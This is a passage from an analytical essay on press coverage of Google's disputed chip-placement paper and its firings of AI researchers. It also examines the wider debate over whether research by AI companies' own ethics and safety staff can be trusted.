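The scientific question is how to arrange the large components of a chip, such as blocks of memory, so that it runs fast and uses little power. In Nature, the Google team described a program that learned to do this by trial and error and produced layouts in under six hours. Chatterjee's group found that two older approaches did better, and academics at the University of California, San Diego, who rebuilt the program in 2023, couldn't confirm its advantage either. Goldie and colleagues objected that the academics hadn't first trained the program on other chips, had used far less computing power and had tested it on outdated designs. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated the tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), using more computing power, newer designs and a version that Google itself had trained.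 Human designers and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, still did better and needed much less computing.

Nature attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated the criticisms. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum with more detail about the method. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal had concluded there was "little that actually needs correcting". The addendum is a good reason to doubt the accusations of misconduct. It doesn't settle whether the method is better than its rivals, because as of November 2025 Google had not released all the data and code outsiders would need to repeat the original experiments.

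Google's best evidence is that it uses the method. Goldie and colleagues list 10, 15 and 25 of the method's layouts in three successive generations of Google's AI chips, and they argue that the company would hardly risk a multibillion-dollar chip programme to protect a research paper. They also describe a blind internal test from May 2020 in which their method beat two commercial tools, 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, with a few ties. They say the tools' licences forbid them to publish such comparisons. Chatterjee's team reached a less favourable conclusion within months, also from tests that outsiders can't check.

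Wakabayashi and Metz were careful not to say which side was right. They ended by quoting Jens Lienig, a professor at the Dresden University of Technology, who said it would be "a really great thing" if the method worked well, "but it is not clear if it is working." Google has since used the method on several more chips, but whether it works better than the alternatives is still in dispute.

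## Did the reporting influence later arguments about research inside AI companies?

Wakabayashi's reporting had its clearest effect in May 2022, when other outlets learned of Chatterjee's dismissal from the story he wrote with Metz. The influence of his 2020 stories about Gebru is much harder to trace because she had announced her exit on Twitter herself, at least a dozen outlets covered it within days, and scholars who later wrote about it mostly cited other journalists.

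### How the 2022 story spread

Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings* credited the Times with the news, and Reuters, in a report published by Inquirer, said the Times had reported it first. The story also spread to a publication for people who run hospitals, Becker's Hospital Review, which summarised it in *Google researchers fired after questioning AI*.

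The public would probably have heard of the dismissal soon anyway. Someone had anonymously posted Chatterjee's rebuttal online in March, Ghahramani had defended the Nature paper on Twitter in April, and Chatterjee's lawsuit followed within days. But reporters who learned of the case from the lawsuit would have seen it as a whistleblower's claim against his employer. Wakabayashi and Metz presented it as another case of Google firing someone who had criticised its AI, and several outlets repeated the comparison with earlier firings.

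Engadget traced Google's trouble with its AI researchers back to Gebru's firing. Becker's called Chatterjee "the third researcher fired after critiquing the company's AI" and attributed this to the Times, which is evidence of direct influence. That description doesn't fit Becker's own account of the earlier cases, in which Google fired Gebru for criticising its approach to minority hiring and Mitchell after she denounced its treatment of Gebru. In July 2023 Bloomberg wrote that Chatterjee was "at least the third researcher to be ousted by Google" after a clash over the use of AI, and didn't mention the Times. Bloomberg may have picked up the comparison from the Times or from an outlet that repeated it, but it could also have counted the cases itself, so its wording is consistent with the Times's influence but doesn't show it.

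Reuters credited the Times for the news but largely ignored its comparison. It covered the events of 2020 in one sentence, about scrutiny of how Google handled personnel complaints and publication, and named neither woman. Its reporter, Paresh Dave, focused more on whether outsiders could trust Google's research. Two employees confirmed to him that the leaked rebuttal was authentic. Patrick Madden, a chip design specialist at Binghamton University, told him he had never before seen a paper in the field without a good point of comparison. One Google researcher complained that the leak had unfairly exposed everything the company published to doubt.

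After Engadget's article appeared, Google pointed to one of Wakabayashi's tweets as a further response. According to Engadget, he had written that one of the Nature paper's authors claimed Chatterjee had harassed her. The tweet may be the source of the harassment claim that Reuters attributed to the Times. Google's use of it shows that the company thought at least part of his reporting helped its case.

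### Who cites the 2020 story

*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* is still the best evidence that Metz and Wakabayashi's first story reached scholars. It cites the story for Kacholia's order, Gebru's view that Google had fired her, and Cornebise's remark about good publicity. The remark directly follows a claim that for-profit companies must "by definition" put returns to investors ahead of responsible AI. It illustrates that claim well but adds little support, since a claim that is true by definition doesn't depend on examples. Kacholia's order and Gebru's view were available from many other sources.

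Six other works that discuss Gebru's exit cite sources other than Wakabayashi, most often Hao. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, cites Hao for the dismissal. Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) does too, and also cites a WIRED article on Gebru's later views. Ben Green, in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), cites Hao and a Reuters report on Google's rules for sensitive research. In the same issue, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti relies on Gebru's tweet, Platformer and The Verge. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) cites a reporter named Johnson, probably Khari Johnson of VentureBeat. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) summarises pieces on Gebru from Quartz, Brookings and WIRED.

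Some of these writers did read the Times. Green cites a 2021 story by Wakabayashi and Kate Conger about Google's renewed interest in Pentagon contracts. Frimpong uses the Times as a source on the 2023 leadership crisis at OpenAI, and the Montreal institute summarises several Times articles on facial recognition. They may have used other sources on Gebru because they wanted to discuss her research, which Hao had explained far more fully. Seven works are a small sample, and people often absorb a news story without citing it, so Wakabayashi's reporting could have had a wider influence than these citations show. Still, Hao's articles seem to have become the more common reference.

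Bender's list of selected press coverage seems to point the same way, though it is weak evidence. It has more than 30 entries, including three articles by Hao, one by Simonite and none from the Times. But Bender compiled it to collect stories about the Stochastic Parrots paper, so it is a better measure of interest in the paper than in the dismissal. Simonite's one entry is a February 2021 article on a list of "bad words", and his long feature on how Google ousted Gebru is missing. The Times story was unlikely to be included because it said little about the paper. Bender did include a CNN article about how Gebru's exit shook Google, so the list isn't strictly limited to the paper. Even so, a reporter could have shaped public opinion of the dismissal without appearing on it.

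### The case against company-funded ethics research

Many of these scholars use Gebru's case to support a broader argument that readers can't trust a company's ethics researchers to criticise its products, because the company decides what they may publish and whether they keep their jobs. Critics had published versions of this argument before she left Google, so the Times can't have started it. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which first appeared in September 2020, compares the technology industry's funding of research with the tobacco industry's. Green describes an article from December 2019 in which Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, accused companies of paying for work on "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions.

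Bietti's examples of ethics washing include companies that hire moral philosophers and give them little power over policy. Hiring respected critics helps a company's image because their reputations carry over to their employer. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which strongly supports Gebru, says that her position led many people to believe in Google's stated commitment to ethics. On this view, Google had benefited from her independence for two years before it objected to her acting independently.

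Gebru's exit gave the critics a concrete case in which managers tried to stop an unwelcome paper. Soon after, Reuters reported that Google had expanded its review of research on "sensitive topics" and had told some authors to "strike a positive tone". Green uses both reports, and *The Grey Hoodie Project* cites the leaked instruction in a passage that must postdate its first version. The instruction is in some ways better evidence than Gebru's case. Her dispute with Google involved personalities, an ultimatum and an angry email, any of which might explain its outcome, while a policy also applies to researchers who have no dispute with the company. The evidence still doesn't fully support the tobacco comparison, because telling scientists to sound positive is less serious than hiding a known danger from customers.

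Jurowetzki and colleagues report that Google accounted for 167 of the full papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, the main AI research conference, with credit for each paper divided among its authors. Stanford was second with 82. They also traced authors' employers across 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and found a growing net flow of researchers from universities to industry, especially from elite institutions. Researchers who worked on deep learning or whose papers had more impact were more likely to move. Those who moved initially gained citations relative to similar colleagues who stayed in universities, but the advantage shrank the longer they stayed in industry.

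Jurowetzki and colleagues conclude that governments should strengthen public research, and they present Gebru's case as a warning that company labs may discourage work that conflicts with their commercial interests. Their data support the recommendation better than the warning. Publication records track researchers' moves and citations, so they can't be used to identify papers a company stopped, and a researcher's citations may fall for reasons unrelated to censorship.

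### The best replies

Dean replied in December 2020 that Google had "a strong track record of publishing work that challenges the status quo", according to Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground*. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the critics, because outsiders see only the papers Google approves for publication.

Axios argued that company researchers can't realistically expect the freedom they would have at a university. Cynthia Yeung, who had spent five years at Google, said more bluntly that researchers lend the company their names for publicity and allow it to censor their work "arbitrarily" in return for Silicon Valley salaries. This is a fair warning to anyone considering such a job, but it also supports the critics, because if companies may censor research as they like, readers have good reason to be wary of whatever they publish.

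A stronger reply is that outsiders can't replace the companies' researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts, reports doubts about the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but it also stresses the companies' skilled researchers and their data on how people use AI. Universities have conflicts of interest too. Axios cited a study finding that more than half of the tenure-track professors at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. Since excluding all industry-funded research would leave little to read, it makes more sense to weigh each finding against its funder's interests. A result that embarrasses the company deserves more trust than one that reassures its customers, because managers had a reason to block only the embarrassing one.

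Bietti warns critics against "ethics bashing", which means treating ethics as nothing more than public relations, or as a distraction from law and politics, because companies have misused the word. Dismissing the Ethical AI team's work merely because Google paid for it would be an example. The Stochastic Parrots paper was written mostly by Google employees, so company researchers can evidently produce serious criticism of their employer's technology. The case casts doubt on whether the employer will let them publish it. But Bietti also argues that corporate ethics programmes are mostly wrong and that ethical work on technology needs institutions outside the companies.

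Google could also reply that it learned from the affair. Engadget noted that the company had investigated Gebru's exit and "promised changes". These included firmer guidance for researchers, which Dean promised in February 2021. Clear rules would address some of Gebru's complaints about the review. It is unclear whether the committee that later rejected Chatterjee's rebuttal was one of the changes. Either way, Google was still judging a paper that criticised it, and better procedure can't remove that conflict of interest.

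There is also no good reason to credit the Times with these changes. Google was under heavy pressure from its own staff. According to Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2,695 Google employees and more than 4,000 other people had signed the letter supporting Gebru by 1 February 2021. Press coverage probably helped the letter spread, but Wakabayashi was one of many reporters who covered it.

Outside checks would do more to restore trust. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) proposes stricter disclosure of conflicts of interest. It also proposes requiring an independent ethics board to approve research on human subjects before publication, perhaps with advance registration of each study. Registration would let outsiders estimate how much research companies start but never publish, which Dean's "track record" leaves out. The approval rule wouldn't have covered the Stochastic Parrots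 paper, which was a critical survey and not an experiment on people. The disclosure rule might have, if it had extended to Google's internal review.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The argument has since moved from single papers to what companies choose to study and how much power their safety staff have. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that, in the work it reviewed, only academics still studied ethics and bias in language models, and attributed this to companies' commercial priorities. If this is right, companies no longer need to suppress awkward papers on the subject because their researchers aren't writing them. But the study also found that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion and medical uses. Since universities neglect these problems almost as much as companies do, commercial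 pressure can't be the whole explanation.

Frimpong proposes a new term, "ethics suppression", for companies that keep their ethics teams and review procedures but gradually reduce their influence over decisions. The term describes power inside a company, unlike ethics washing, which concerns its image. He cites Gebru's and Mitchell's dismissals as evidence about Google. The case was therefore still part of the debate in 2026, though through Hao's reporting rather than Wakabayashi's.

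His evidence is thin in places. He worked alone from public documents, and he supports a claim about cuts to Google's responsible innovation staff with a 2019 article about the company's short-lived outside ethics board. He also blames competition between AI companies for the loss of influence. That is plausible for the years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Google's managers ordered Gebru to withdraw her paper two years earlier.

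People also cite cases other than Google's. In *Studying People to Study AI*, two of the experts brought up Facebook's 2014 "emotional contagion" study as a failure of research ethics in industry. Facebook published research that many people thought it should never have done, which is almost the reverse of Gebru's complaint.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 resembles the dispute at Google, but the similarity alone doesn't show that the earlier reporting influenced him. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded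 that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quoted his complaint that the company "has thrived by trial and error".

Like Gebru, Robinson worked on the risks of his employer's products and criticised the company in public as he left. But he resigned, while Google ended Gebru's employment, and his main complaint was about the pace of launches, not a paper that managers had stopped. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, introduced him as the latest of several tech employees to quit over AI safety. His departure is relevant to whether the public can trust companies' accounts of their own safety, since he was responsible for many of OpenAI's. Connecting it with Wakabayashi's reporting would require more specific evidence, such as a statement by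 Robinson that Gebru's treatment, or the coverage of it, had affected his decision to leave or to speak out.
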